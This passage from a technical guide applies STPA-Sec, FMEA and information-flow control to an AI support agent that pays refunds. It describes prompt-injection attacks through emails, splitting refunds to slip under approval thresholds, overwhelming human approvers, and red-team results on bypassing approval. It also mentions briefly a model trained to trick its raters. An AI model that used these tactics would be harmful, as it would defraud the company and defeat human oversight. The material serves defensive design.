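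| Model | Version change | The new version obeys notices that the old one ignored | Accidental |
| Model | Invented facts | The model promises a discount that doesn't exist | Accidental |
| Model | Lost context | The application cuts a long exchange, and the cancellation date drops out | Both |
| Tools | Stale or false results | A search returns a booking as it was before this morning's change | Both |
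| Tools | Outage | The mail server is down | Both |
| People | Haste | Sixty refunds are waiting for the approver on a Friday afternoon | Both |
| People | Habituation | After hundreds of correct refunds, the approver stops reading | Accidental |

Injected instructions can be accidental as well as deliberate. If a customer forwards a message in which her travel agent wrote "please refund this in full", the model may take that sentence as an instruction. An attacker can also cause several disturbances that look accidental, for example by padding an email until the application cuts out an important part of the exchange.

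Attacks on machines and people can also take this form. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) lists attacks that participants devised in a wargame about a drone swarm, including flooding the network to slow down critical processes, overwhelming the human operator with alerts, and using false alarms to poison a language model's memory. For the support agent, the equivalent of too many alerts would be many refund requests just above 200 euros arriving at once, with a fraudulent one among them.

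The "kind" column has little effect on which constraints the team needs. *SAFE and Secure*, which presents another hazard analysis, separates the cause of an error from its immediate effect on a component. If the mail server is down, the customer gets no answer, whether a disk failed or an attacker overloaded it. The cause matters more for estimating how often the disturbance will occur. A team can count last year's disk failures and expect a similar number this year, but attacks may become much more frequent once somebody finds one that works.

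No entry in the table is a loss scenario by itself. The version change does no harm until a false notice arrives, and the notice might have had no effect on the old version, so a team that reviewed the two disturbances separately could accept both.

### STPA-Sec

Young and Leveson's security extension keeps the order of the analysis. The team still begins with the losses it wants to prevent and considers the attacker only at the fourth step. For each possible cause in a scenario, Leveson and Thomas add a question about what an adversary could do. For the control algorithm, the analyst asks how an adversary could introduce the flaw. For commands and feedback, the analyst asks how an adversary could inject, spoof, tamper with, intercept or read them. For the controlled process, the analyst asks how an adversary could interfere so that a correct command has no effect.

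Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019), in *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA*, quote Young and Leveson as describing the change as a shift in attention from threats, as the immediate cause of a loss, to the structure that let the system become vulnerable. Yu et al. (2021), in *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, also take from Young and Leveson a distinction between tactics, which deal with particular threats, and strategy, which deals with outcomes. They compare the strategic approach to strengthening a castle's walls whoever the enemy is.

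This approach is practical because a team can list the few states it must avoid, though not every future attack, and one constraint may block many routes to such a state. Walsh and colleagues apply this to systems with AI controllers. They argue that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws and differ mainly in intent, so fixing a flaw may prevent both. The limit on total refunds supports their argument because it stops both the false notice and the double payment.

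But an attacker can target the constraint itself. The limit on refunds works only if the figure for the amount owed is correct. The slow payment service will not alter that figure, but a thief with an employee's password can change the fare in the booking record and then request a refund. The gate will compare the payment with the altered record and allow it. To find this attack, the analyst has to consider who could change the record, and STPA-Sec offers only a general question about tampering.

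### The objection that STPA-Sec under-describes attackers

Several researchers have made this objection after trying the method. Yu et al. say that Schmittner, Ma and Puschner reported in 2016 that STPA-Sec gives too little guidance on how deliberate attacks come about, leaves out data exchanges not directly connected to controlling the process, and can't cover properties such as confidentiality.

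Yu et al. trace the gap to the control diagram. For a vehicle's software update, the diagram shows a request and a response, and the analyst asks whether the vehicle might accept an illegal request or lose a valid response. An eavesdropper changes neither message, so no command becomes unsafe and the analysis has no obvious place for eavesdropping.

For the support agent, the complaint about confidentiality is only partly right. H-1 is a breach of confidentiality, and the team found it through the ordinary first step by listing a data leak as a loss. But H-1 concerns messages to customers, and the operator also receives logs of the runs that contain emails and booking records. A thief who copies the logs causes L-2 without any outgoing message or any of the 15 unsafe control actions. The team might find this threat by asking Leveson and Thomas's question about who could read the feedback,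 because the logs are feedback to the operator. But a forgotten backup of the logs would not appear in the control structure.

In the peer review of Yu et al., published in PeerJ's *Review History*, a reviewer writes that it isn't clear why the lack of IT-centric information is a limitation. The reviewer suggests calling the new method an augmentation that changes the scope of STPA-Sec. The published article still refers to limitations, but it also describes its method as reorienting the scope. A team that has to protect the logs needs an additional technique in either case.

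Schmittner and colleagues proposed a set of prompts for the analyst to use in the fourth step as a remedy. Torkildson and colleagues cite "tampered feedback" and the deliberate congestion of a feedback path as examples. These help an analyst think of attacks on the paths that the diagram shows as arrows, but not of data that no arrow represents.

To cover the threats to data that STPA-Sec overlooks, Torkildson and colleagues combined it with several threat-modelling methods and tried each combination on a three-metre model of an autonomous ship. With a diagram of the data flows, they found five threats that STPA-Sec alone had missed, mostly unencrypted connections. Misuse cases, which describe how somebody might abuse each function, added two, and attack trees added one. These numbers are small and come from a single boat that the team had analysed before, so they are weak evidence for ranking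 the methods. The unencrypted connections do fit the objection, though, because they can leak data while the ship steers correctly.

Yu et al. object that this data-flow diagram came from replacing the arrows of the control structure one by one, so it could have the same gaps. The criticism is fair for the first diagram that Torkildson and colleagues drew, but for a second analysis they added flows that the control structure didn't contain, including a 4G connection. They also recommend doing the security analysis before STPA and returning to it afterwards. Yu et al. build the data flows into STPA itself, in a variant called STPA-DFSec. They applied both versions to a digital car key and concluded that theirs finds information-related problems more directly.

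Data flows still don't describe the attacker. Altawairqi and Maarek (2019), in *Exploring the Modeling of Attack Strategies for STPA*, argue that a security scenario also needs the attacker's intentions and capabilities and the parts of the system the attacker can reach. They propose a tree with only the attacker's intentions at the top. The next level lists ways of tampering with each element of the control loop, and the bottom level lists the weaknesses in actual components that make the tampering possible. The team can attach defences to the ways of tampering.

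For the support agent, the attacker's aim might be "obtain a refund that the company does not owe". The next level would include misleading the model, changing the booking record and keeping a fact from the approver. The analyst would then have to look for concrete ways to change the booking record, and would probably find the use of a stolen password, which the constraint on refunds did not rule out.

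Altawairqi and Maarek also suggest profiling attackers by skill and motive, so that a team can concentrate on the attacks a given person could carry out. They illustrate the approach with an attack on a German steel mill but don't measure whether the approach finds more than STPA-Sec does. They also caution that a profile should not keep the team from considering other attackers. For the false refund notice, a profile would narrow the search very little, since the attack requires only an email account and a plausible paragraph.

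## Failure mode and effects analysis, component by component

An FMEA of the support agent starts from a list of its parts rather than its commands. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) divides the work into four tasks: set the scope, identify how each part can fail, work out the effects and possible causes, and rate each failure. The analysts then recommend actions to address the causes.

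Course slides from Florida International University (FIU, 2012) recommend a team of five to seven people that includes outside suppliers. For the support agent, the most important supplier is the model provider. If no one from the provider takes part, the team has to rely on published documentation and its own tests.

### The worksheet

The team records the analysis in a table with one row for each way a part can fail. The columns are:

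- Component and function: the part and what it is supposed to do.
- Failure mode: the way in which the part does not do it.
- Effect: what follows for the whole system. For the support agent, this is one of the unsafe states.
- Cause: why the part fails. One failure mode can have several causes.
- Existing control: anything that already prevents the cause or reveals the failure.
- Severity (S): how bad the effect is, from 1 (barely noticeable) to 10 (worst).
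- Occurrence (O): how often the failure happens, from 1 (extremely rarely) to 10 (extremely often).
- Detection (D): how well the controls reveal the failure before it does harm. This scale runs backwards, so 1 means that they almost certainly will and 10 that they almost certainly won't.
- Risk priority number (RPN): the product S × O × D, which lies between 1 and 1,000.

The last column usually records the action the team chooses. The four rows below are for the support agent, and all the ratings are invented.

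| Component and function | Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Existing control | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| search_bookings: find the sender's bookings | Also returns the booking of a customer with the same name | The reply contains that booking [H-1] | The search matches on name alone | None | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |
| Model: choose the right tool calls | Obeys a false refund notice in an email | The company pays a refund it does not owe [H-2] | Instructions and customers' text share one context | The gate escalates refunds above 200 euros | 5 | 4 | 9 | 180 |
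| Tool gate: check every tool call | Stops responding, and calls go through unchecked | Large refunds skip the approver [H-2] | The application treats silence as permission | An alarm when the gate stops responding | 7 | 2 | 3 | 42 |
| Approver's screen: show what the approver needs to decide | Leaves out the cancellation date | The approver releases a refund the company does not owe [H-2] | The screen shows only the model's summary | None | 6 | 5 | 8 | 240 |

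FMEA easily finds failures like the one in the gate's row because the team asks what happens if each part stops, including what happens to a tool call while the gate is down. If the application lets the call through, large refunds go out unapproved. If it holds the call, customers wait and the system may enter H-3. The programmer who wrote the code that handles this case may not have thought of it as a safety decision.

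The team wrote the search's function as "find the sender's bookings", so returning two customers' bookings is a failure and has a row in the analysis. If they had written "return all bookings under a given name", the same behaviour would have been correct and the row would not exist. An FMEA can therefore include accidents in which every part works as designed, but only if somebody has already thought about what the part should do for the whole system.

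The last row shows another limit of FMEA, which considers one failure at a time. A missing date does no harm when the company owes the refund, so harm occurs only if the model proposes a wrong refund and the screen also hides the evidence. The team has to decide whether the occurrence score of 5 measures how often the date is missing or how often a missing date lets a wrong refund through, and two teams could reasonably decide differently.

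### What the risk priority number hides

Teams traditionally start with the row that has the highest RPN. In the table, that puts the approver's screen ahead of the data leak. Suppose the team now adds a second failure mode for the model, a rude reply, and rates it 3 for severity, 9 for occurrence and 8 for detection. The two calculations are:

- data leak: 9 × 3 × 8 = 216
- rude reply: 3 × 9 × 8 = 216

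The company would apologise for the rude reply, but after the leak it would have to tell a customer that a stranger has her travel dates and phone number. Quality Digest (2020) gives a similar example from manufacturing, with two defects whose ratings, 10, 8, 3 and 3, 8, 10, both multiply to 240. The defect with severity 10 can kill a customer, while the one with severity 3 is a minor annoyance.

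The ratings are only ranks, so a severity of 9 is worse than a severity of 3 but not necessarily three times as bad. Suppose, with invented figures, that a leak costs the company 100,000 euros and happens in one run in 10,000, while a rude reply costs 50 euros and happens in one run in 20. Detection is equal for both, so it doesn't affect the comparison. On average, leaks cost 10 euros per run and rude replies cost 2.50 euros. If a leak cost only 10,000 euros, leaks would average 1 euro per run, less than rude replies. The leak could still rank 9 and the rude reply 3 in either case, so both RPNs would stay at 216.

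Many different combinations of ratings have the same product. AIAG and VDA (2019), the American and German car industry associations, illustrate this with a risk priority number (RPN) of 80. Of the 1,000 possible combinations, 21 multiply to 80, and their severity ratings range from 1 to 10.

The product also magnifies small disagreements. If one rater scores the data leak one point lower on every scale, the product is 8 × 2 × 7 = 112. If another scores it one point higher on every scale, the product is 10 × 4 × 9 = 360. This problem remains when language models draft the worksheet. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) lists inconsistent ratings among the models' drawbacks and calls for a person to validate them.

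An RPN can also mislead a team comparing repairs. Narrowing the search to the sender's own bookings might lower the leak's occurrence rating from 3 to 1, for an RPN of 72. A monitor that scans outgoing mail might lower the detection rating from 8 to 3, for an RPN of 81, which makes the two repairs look almost equally good. But if the monitor raises its alarm only after the mail server has sent the message, the other customer's data has already leaked. The team should not have lowered the detection rating in that case, and nobody could spot the mistake from the RPN alone.

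### Action Priority

The car industry had doubts about the RPN well before replacing it. AIAG (2008) suggested in its manual that teams should not use the RPN as their main way of assessing risk. In April 2019, AIAG and VDA published a joint handbook that replaced the RPN with Action Priority tables. SAE International (2021), an engineering standards body, added Action Priority to its own FMEA standard, J1739.

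The team still rates severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, but instead of multiplying the ratings, it looks them up in a table that assigns each of the 1,000 combinations a high, medium or low priority. Severity has the most weight in the table, followed by occurrence and then detection. As Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number* explains, the team must find a suitable action or improve its controls if the priority is high, should do so if it is medium, and may do so if it is low. The levels rank the need for action, so a low priority does not show that the risk is small.

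Because the table gives severity the most weight, it can rank the data leak above the rude reply even though their RPNs are equal. The previous method would also have flagged the leak, since according to Quality Digest it required attention for any failure mode with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN. Teams that sorted their spreadsheets by RPN alone were ignoring part of that method.

A team building an agent can adopt the idea more easily than the tables, which manufacturers wrote for vehicles. The team has to decide what a severity of 9 means when nobody can be injured, as Khlaaf and colleagues did for Codex. For the support agent, the rule might be that any leak of another customer's data rates at least 9 and a single wrong refund below 200 euros rates at most 5. The company's managers should set such rules before the team rates any rows, because a team that knows which repairs are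 expensive may be tempted to rate those failures lower.

### Occurrence and the attacker who retries

AIAG and VDA offer an alternative occurrence table that counts incidents per thousand items or vehicles. That makes sense for brake hoses, which no one is repeatedly trying to break. If ten in a thousand crack, a driver has a 1 percent chance of getting a bad one.

An attacker who fails will try again, and sending 200 emails costs almost nothing. If a false refund notice works on 1 percent of attempts, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 percent. A team rating this row would call the attack rare if it used the success rate per email, but very likely if it used the attacker's chance of eventual success.

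The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that each has the same 1 percent chance, but either assumption could be wrong. Suppose that 1 percent of wordings always work on the model and the other 99 percent never do. An attacker who picks one wording at random and sends it 200 times has a 1 percent chance of success, because every copy gets the same result, while an attacker who picks a new wording at random for each email has the full 87 percent chance. The average success rate per email is 1 percent in both cases. An attacker who learns from the model's replies will do better still, because later attempts become more likely to work.

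Detection can lower the attacker's chance of success, but only if the company reacts before the attack succeeds. Suppose the company notices 5 percent of failed attempts and blocks the attacker as soon as it notices one. Each attempt succeeds with a probability of 0.01, and fails and gets noticed with a probability of 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495. The attacker's chance of succeeding before the block is at most 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0495), or about 17 percent, however many emails he sends. An attacker who can return under a new address gets that chance again each time. Detection therefore changes how often the attack succeeds, whereas an RPN treats the two as separate factors.

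Testing can't easily justify a low occurrence rating. To keep the probability that any of 200 independent attempts succeeds to 1 percent or less, each attempt must succeed less than about once in 20,000 times. Showing that with 95 percent confidence would take roughly 60,000 test runs without a success. For any failure that an outsider can trigger at will, it is safer to assume a high occurrence rating and look for a control that works even when an attack on the model succeeds, such as the gate's limit on total refunds.

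### Adding vulnerabilities and threat agents

In 2014, Schmittner and colleagues, who later criticised STPA-Sec, extended the worksheet to cover attacks. Their method is called failure mode, vulnerabilities and effects analysis (FMVEA), and *Modeling Interdependent Cybersecurity Threats Using Bayesian Networks* (2025) describes cars and aircraft electronics as typical fields for FMVEA.

*Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods* (2017) sets out the procedure. The team lists the components and picks one. It identifies the component's threat modes, which are the ways an attacker could make it misbehave, alongside its failure modes. It then determines the effect of each and rates the severity. Where an ordinary FMEA would ask only for causes, the team also looks for vulnerabilities and for threat agents, the people or groups who might exploit them. The probability of an attack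 comes from four ratings:

- attack probability = (motivation + capabilities) + (reachability + unusualness)
- risk number = severity × attack probability

Motivation and capabilities describe the threat agent, while reachability and unusualness describe how exposed the system is. Unusualness presumably matters because an attacker can practise on a product that anybody can buy, but not on one that exists in a single factory. For an accidental failure, the team uses the probability of the failure instead of the probability of an attack.

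In the support agent's worksheet, the team would add a vulnerability (the model may follow instructions in an email) and a threat agent (a customer who wants money) to the model's row. It would add a thief who asks for someone else's booking by name to the search's row, which already lists the accidental mix-up. The team would then rate the thief and the mix-up separately, which is better because only the thief will try again with a new email after failing.

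The arithmetic is less convincing. Adding the ratings lets a high one offset a low one, so a component that no outsider can reach may still get a middling probability if the attackers are skilled and motivated. For the false refund notice, the typical attacker is an ordinary customer with no technical skill, so the capabilities rating lowers the sum even though the attack needs no skill. A team could correct this by rating capabilities relative to what the attack requires. FMVEA also multiplies ranks, as the RPN does, and none of its four ratings measures the number of attempts. CVSS, the scoring system for vulnerabilities in application security, addresses some of the same questions.

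### An FMEA of clinical summaries

Occurrence is easier to estimate when nobody is attacking, because a team can sample the output and count the errors. In *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026) did this kind of work on hospital discharge summaries written by a language model, using failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA), the version of FMEA that ranks failures by how critical they are. They studied errors in a summary that could lead to wrong treatment, not deliberate attacks.

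Eight experts from several disciplines drew up the list of failure modes from the literature and brainstorming. They shortened the scales for occurrence, severity and detectability from ten points to five. GPT-OSS 120B, an openly available model, then generated 36 summaries for four patients from real records of the Geneva University Hospitals. Reviewers independently marked the errors in these summaries in two rounds.

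The final framework has 14 failure modes, grouped into categories. Agreement between reviewers improved from one round to the next, reaching "moderate-to-substantial" for identifying the failure modes and "good" for rating severity and detectability. The evaluators gave the framework an average of 79.2 out of 100 on an adapted version of a standard usability questionnaire and were confident in their assessments.

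These results suggest that people can apply an FMEA to free text and reach similar ratings, which was not obvious beforehand. However, the 36 summaries covered only four patients, and summaries of the same patient probably share many of the same difficulties, so they provide less evidence than summaries of 36 different patients would. Reviewers can also agree perfectly and still be wrong if they overlook the same kind of error. The study tested whether reviewers agreed and found the framework usable, and a different study would be needed to establish a link between high ratings and actual harm to patients.

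The company that runs the support agent could use the same procedure for H-4, messages that contradict the booking record or the refund terms. Two employees could each check the same 50 replies against the records, compare their ratings, rewrite any definitions they had interpreted differently and then rate a new batch. They could then base the occurrence rating in the worksheet on a count. For false refund notices, a count would show only how many attackers had tried so far.

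### Catalogues of failure modes and completed FMEAs

A completed FMEA covers a particular system, rates each failure on stated scales and records what the team decided to do about it. Many publications about agents list failure modes without these other elements.

Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, published the best-known list of failure modes for AI agents in April 2025. Bryan, Severi and colleagues state in *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* that they conducted a failure mode and effects analysis of current and expected agents. According to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), they collected failures from the red team's tests, had groups across the company review the list, and interviewed outside developers.

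The taxonomy has 27 failure modes. It separates security failures, in which the system loses confidentiality, integrity or availability, from safety failures, which harm users or society. It also separates failures that occur only in agents from those that already existed in other AI systems but matter more in agents. Each entry describes the failure, its likely effects, where it tends to occur and some sample scenarios. The entries don't rate severity, occurrence or detection. Ratings would make little sense at this level because poisoned memory, for example, is serious in an agent that manages payments but harmless in one without memory. Bryan and colleagues note that not every entry applies to every system and that the list is incomplete.

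Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven failure modes after a year of attacks on deployed agents. In most of them, an attacker misleads an agent, for example through tool descriptions with hidden instructions, images that the agent reads differently from a person, or false statements early in a session that distort later decisions. In one, agents deceive other agents about their permissions. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) treats such multi-agent failures separately.

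The update also describes how often the attacks worked, but gives no counts. The red team bypassed human approval most consistently, at "very high frequency". It wore reviewers down with requests, took advantage of systems that asked for approval only some of the time, and split a harmful action into steps that each looked too small to review. Six refunds of 190 euros would be an example. These findings come from skilled, persistent testers, so they describe a determined attacker better than a rate per email would. However, nobody can convert them into a rating from 1 to 10 for another company's agent.

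Microsoft advises writing the approval request shown on the approver's screen from the tool call itself instead of the agent's description of it. That would prevent the model from misstating the amount, but it would not supply the cancellation date, which isn't part of the call to issue_refund.

One of the new entries, that an agent may reveal its tool names, its instructions or the rule that decides when it asks for approval, would be easy to underrate. For the support agent, the immediate effect might be an email that mentions the 200-euro limit, which a team might give a severity of 2. But the customer can then stay under the limit by asking for 190 euros. Microsoft found that many of its most damaging attacks depended on such details, which the testers often obtained by asking. The disclosure makes the failure in another row more likely, and a worksheet that rates each row separately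 has no place to record that.

Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, list 12 agent failures and rate five as critical and seven as high. They call the ratings illustrative and not empirically validated. Because no failure is rated below "high", the ratings would not help a team much in choosing where to start. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes an "AI-FMEA" that links failure modes to typical causes, observable signals and controls. The signals help a team fill in the detection column, where it has to say what somebody would see, such as a tool that times out or whose data format has changed.

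*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) fills in one row for a much larger danger. The component is the training that uses people's ratings to align a model with human wishes, and the failure is that the model learns to trick the raters and later takes harmful actions. The paper rates severity as catastrophic, occurrence as "low but non-zero" and the chance of detection as extremely low, and combines these into an extreme criticality score. If a team scored these ratings as 10, 2 and 10, the RPN would be 200, lower than the 240 for the support agent's approval screen. The paper's conclusion that the danger deserves more investment may well be right, but it depends on giving severity extra weight.

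Two other projects apply FMEA to specific tools. Faught, Klages and colleagues had six medical physicists list the failure modes of a language model that advises on policies in radiation oncology. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, used an adapted FMEA to sort warnings from an already running agent that checked documents for a financial audit. They ran it 220 times on 120 artificial sets of documents. They replaced FMEA's detection rating with a rating for exposure, meaning how much of the system a failure affects and for how long, because their monitors had already detected every failure on the list.

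Boston and colleagues used rules that sent 10,210 marginal findings to automatic tracking and 243 critical ones, or about one finding in 43, to people for review. Review work would have fallen just as much if the rules had labeled the wrong findings critical. They had also planted errors in some of the documents, but the monitors could not distinguish those documents from clean ones because faults in the connections between the agent's parts masked the errors. A team that based its occurrence ratings on the monitors' logs would therefore have measured the connection faults instead of the planted errors.

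## Turning unsafe states into enforced mitigations

Inverting H-1 gave the constraint that a message to a customer must not contain another customer's booking, but the tool gate can't enforce that sentence as it stands. A program can search a draft reply for a booking number or a surname, but it may not recognise the same booking when the model describes it in other words. The team has to get from the constraint to something that a person can test and a program can check:

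- Requirement: The agent may write only to somebody who has the right to see every booking it has read in that run.
- Rule: Before each send_mail, the gate looks up the owner of every booking that search_bookings has returned in the run. If the recipient has no right to see one of them, the gate blocks the call.

To test the requirement, the team can create two customers with the same name, let the agent search for one, and check that no email goes out. The rule is stricter than the constraint because it also blocks a harmless reply that mentions only the right booking when the search returned both. But it works regardless of how the model words the reply or whether the model followed a planted instruction.

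### The calendar agent

Doshi and colleagues apply the same steps to a calendar agent. The agent resolves scheduling conflicts with three tools: list_events shows all events with their details, update_event changes one, and send_email sends a message. A user adds a noon appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which conflicts with a work meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to three o'clock, and the user agrees. The agent then emails the user's colleagues about the new time and discloses details of the medical appointment. Nobody attacked the agent, and the user had approved the move but not the text of the email.

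The user values privacy and the other attendees value timely notice. From the corresponding losses, Doshi and colleagues derive two requirements:

- REQ1: A notification contains only the essential details of the event (time, location, title and description). It contains no private information, such as a personal reason for the change, unless the user explicitly authorises it.
- REQ2: When the agent changes an event, it promptly notifies all the other attendees.

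An agent that never sent email would meet REQ1 and fail REQ2, so the team needs both. But "private" and "promptly" are still matters of judgement. The paper therefore turns each requirement into a specification that a program can check:

- SPEC1: All details of an event are private to people who are not attending it. Anything derived from private information is at least as private. Users may confirm the privacy labels, and each send_email must leave out data that is private to its recipient.
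- SPEC2: Each update_event must be directly followed by one send_email to every attendee.

SPEC1 limits where data may flow. Under REQ1, a program would have to work out from the title that the appointment is sensitive, and a model asked to do this could get it wrong. Under SPEC1, the appointment is private from Bob because he isn't invited, and the same would be true of a haircut appointment. SPEC2 limits the order of calls and replaces "promptly" with "directly followed by".

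### Four tiers of enforcement

Doshi and colleagues sort the rules into four tiers. A blocklist denies unacceptable flows, such as private data going into send_email. A mustlist requires certain calls, such as sending emails after a change. An allowlist permits safe calls without asking the user, such as the first notification to each attendee. Confirmation leaves ambiguous or high-stakes decisions to the user, such as whether an email may include private information. A program outside the agent should enforce all four tiers.

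The team still has to choose how strict to make each rule. The paper's strictest version blocks send_email after any call to list_events. But the calendar agent has to list events to find a conflict, so this rule, taken literally, would also block the notifications that SPEC2 requires. Hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email would avoid the problem. A looser rule suggested in the paper requires confirmation only when an email goes outside the company. This rule would not have stopped the medical leak, which went to colleagues.

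For the support agent, one rule in each tier could look like this:

| Tier | Rule | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Block send_mail if the run has read a booking that the recipient has no right to see [H-1] | A woman who writes on her husband's behalf gets no answer from the agent, even if he asked her to write |
| Mustlist | Every run must end with a reply or a handover to a person [H-3] | Staff receive spam and automatic replies that the agent could have ignored |
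| Allowlist | A refund of up to 200 euros needs no approval if all refunds on the booking, including unconfirmed ones, stay within what the company owes [H-2] | The agent can't make a small goodwill payment that the terms don't require |
| Confirmation | A refund above 200 euros waits for the approver, who sees the booking record beside the request [H-2] | Customers wait, and a long queue can cause H-5 |

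If every run had to end with a reply, the mustlist would conflict with the blocklist, which stops a run from replying once it has read a stranger's booking. The handover gives such a run a permitted way to end. The gate that enforces the blocklist can't enforce the mustlist, because it can block the model's calls but can't force the model to make one. The program that starts the runs has to check whether each one ended with a reply and pass the email to a person if it didn't.

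### Information flow control

SPEC1 and the support agent's blocklist rule are both examples of information flow control, which attaches a label to each piece of data and passes it on to everything derived from that data. A confidentiality label can be the set of people who may read the data. If a text draws on two sources, only people who may read both sources may read the text, so its label is the intersection of the two sets. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, so only B and C may read a summary of both.

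Suppose search_bookings returns the bookings of two customers who share a name. Each booking may be read only by its own customer and the company. A reply written with both bookings in the context may therefore be read only by the company, so the gate blocks sending it to either customer. The gate allows a message only if *R* ⊆ *S*, where *R* is the set of recipients and *S* is the set of people who may read all the data in the context. This policy limits what a prompt injection can achieve, but *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) notes that it doesn't prevent injection by itself, because planted text can still influence the tool call.

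A companion policy on trust treats anything derived from untrusted data as untrusted, and the gate allows a consequential call only if the model decided on it in a context without untrusted data. This works well when, as Kolluri and colleagues assume, the user is trusted and attacks come through outside sources. In the support agent, however, the customer's own email is untrusted, so issue_refund would never pass and a person would have to approve every refund. The team would do better to compare each refund with the amount owed.

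As a run continues, labels spread and the agent can do less and less, a problem researchers call label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated it without a language model, using tasks of up to 20 tool calls shared among several agents. The study measured the proportion of calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. Labels spread less when agents could pass data directly to each other and when a few agents held all the sensitive tools. Even the best layout could not prevent agents from losing capabilities, so the paper calls for declassification, a controlled step that relaxes a label. *APPA* (2026) proposes recovery steps that the policy permits, instead of the usual response of aborting the task. The support agent could recover from the mix-up by starting a new run that searches by booking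 number, so the second customer's data never enters the new run's context.

Kolluri and colleagues report that earlier agents with such controls completed up to 30 percent fewer tasks on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with planted attacks. They consider the comparison unfair because, in practice, a person would need to approve every consequential call the unprotected agent made. When they counted only tasks finished without any approval, using OpenAI's o3-mini model, the unprotected agent completed 24.3 percent, the same agent with basic flow control completed 35.5 percent, and their own design, which plans around the rules, completed 59.1 percent. This count assumes that calls that pass the rules need no human check. That is reasonable for prompt injection, but Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that the rules don't cover a model that invents a fact or misreads a task.

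### Labels and the check in Alloy

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, has only a few optional annotations and advises users to treat tools as untrusted. Doshi and colleagues would require each tool's server to supply labels stating at least what the tool can do, whether its data is confidential, and whether its output is verified or untrusted. The gate could then block data tagged "private" from reaching a tool tagged "external_write", and ask the user when the tag for personal information is "unsure".

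A company can vouch for the labels on its own tools. For tools from elsewhere, Doshi and colleagues suggest relying on trusted vendors or requiring certification. Letting a language model write the labels would be cheaper. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a model label tools from their names, descriptions and input formats. On 100 new tools, chosen to include hard cases, the model's full set of action labels matched the human set 69 percent of the time. In a simulation, rules that banned one kind of action missed 14 percent of the tools they should have stopped. Yan concludes that the method isn't reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own.

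Doshi and colleagues checked their rules in Alloy, a language for describing a system in logic. They described the steps of a run, the tools, and messages labelled for confidentiality and integrity. A condition named private_leak is true if private data reaches an unauthorised tool. Alloy's analyser searches every possible run up to a fixed length for one in which the condition is true. It quickly found a leak without the rules and none with them. Harmless runs, such as creating an event, moving it and emailing the participants, were still possible under the rules. This matters because rules that blocked everything would also have prevented every leak.

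The result covers only runs up to the chosen length. It also applies to a description of the agent rather than a running system, so the check would miss a real email tool that saved copies in a shared folder. The check would not catch a false label either. Some of the rules require only that a confirmation step occur, so a user who clicks "yes" without reading satisfies them.

The paper lists building a policy engine for real agents as future work. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) cites the proposal and describes a working program that authorises each action before the agent can carry it out, but claims no formal guarantee for it. A team that wants both a working program and a formal guarantee would have to model its own authorisation program and then check that the code matches the model.

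### What a mitigation can do

Mitigations for the same unsafe state can act at different points. Those for H-1 include:

| Effect | Mitigation for H-1 | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the state | search_bookings returns only the sender's bookings | A thief writes from the customer's own mailbox |
| Block the action | The gate stops a message if the recipient may not see everything the run has read | The booking system lists the wrong owner |
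| Detect it | A monitor scans sent mail for other customers' booking numbers | The data has already left |
| Limit the loss | search_bookings leaves out phone numbers | The recipient still learns the travel dates |

Removing the unsafe state is usually best because it depends least on what happens later in the run. The narrower search keeps other customers' private data (condition P in the earlier formula) out of the context. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C similarly recommends that a model have only a party's privileges while it processes text from that party. For H-2, however, removing the state entirely would mean taking away issue_refund, and the company wants the agent to pay refunds.

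Blocking also helps with detection. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so failed tool calls can reveal one early. The gate should log each block, and somebody should read the log soon enough to act on it. David C also suggests that if the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit a language model.

### Fixed rules and classifiers

Many products use a classifier, a model that flags text or actions that look dangerous. A classifier can recognise things that nobody could write a rule for, but it sometimes makes mistakes. The gate's rule for H-1 gives the same result every time, provided that its labels are correct and every call passes through the gate.

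A filter for known attack phrases offers little protection, even if it looks like a fixed rule. David C warns against relying on one because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways. The blocklist in Doshi and colleagues' scheme restricts where data can go, so rewording the attack doesn't bypass it.

Defences that rely on recognising attacks have done badly against attackers who adapt. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a test in which Zhan and colleagues got past each of eight published defences against indirect prompt injection more than half the time. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 4.2 percent of ordinary attacks and 2.6 percent of adaptive ones succeeded against a defence outside the model. These are preliminary results from a tiny sample, and the paper says they don't allow a controlled comparison with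 defences inside the model.

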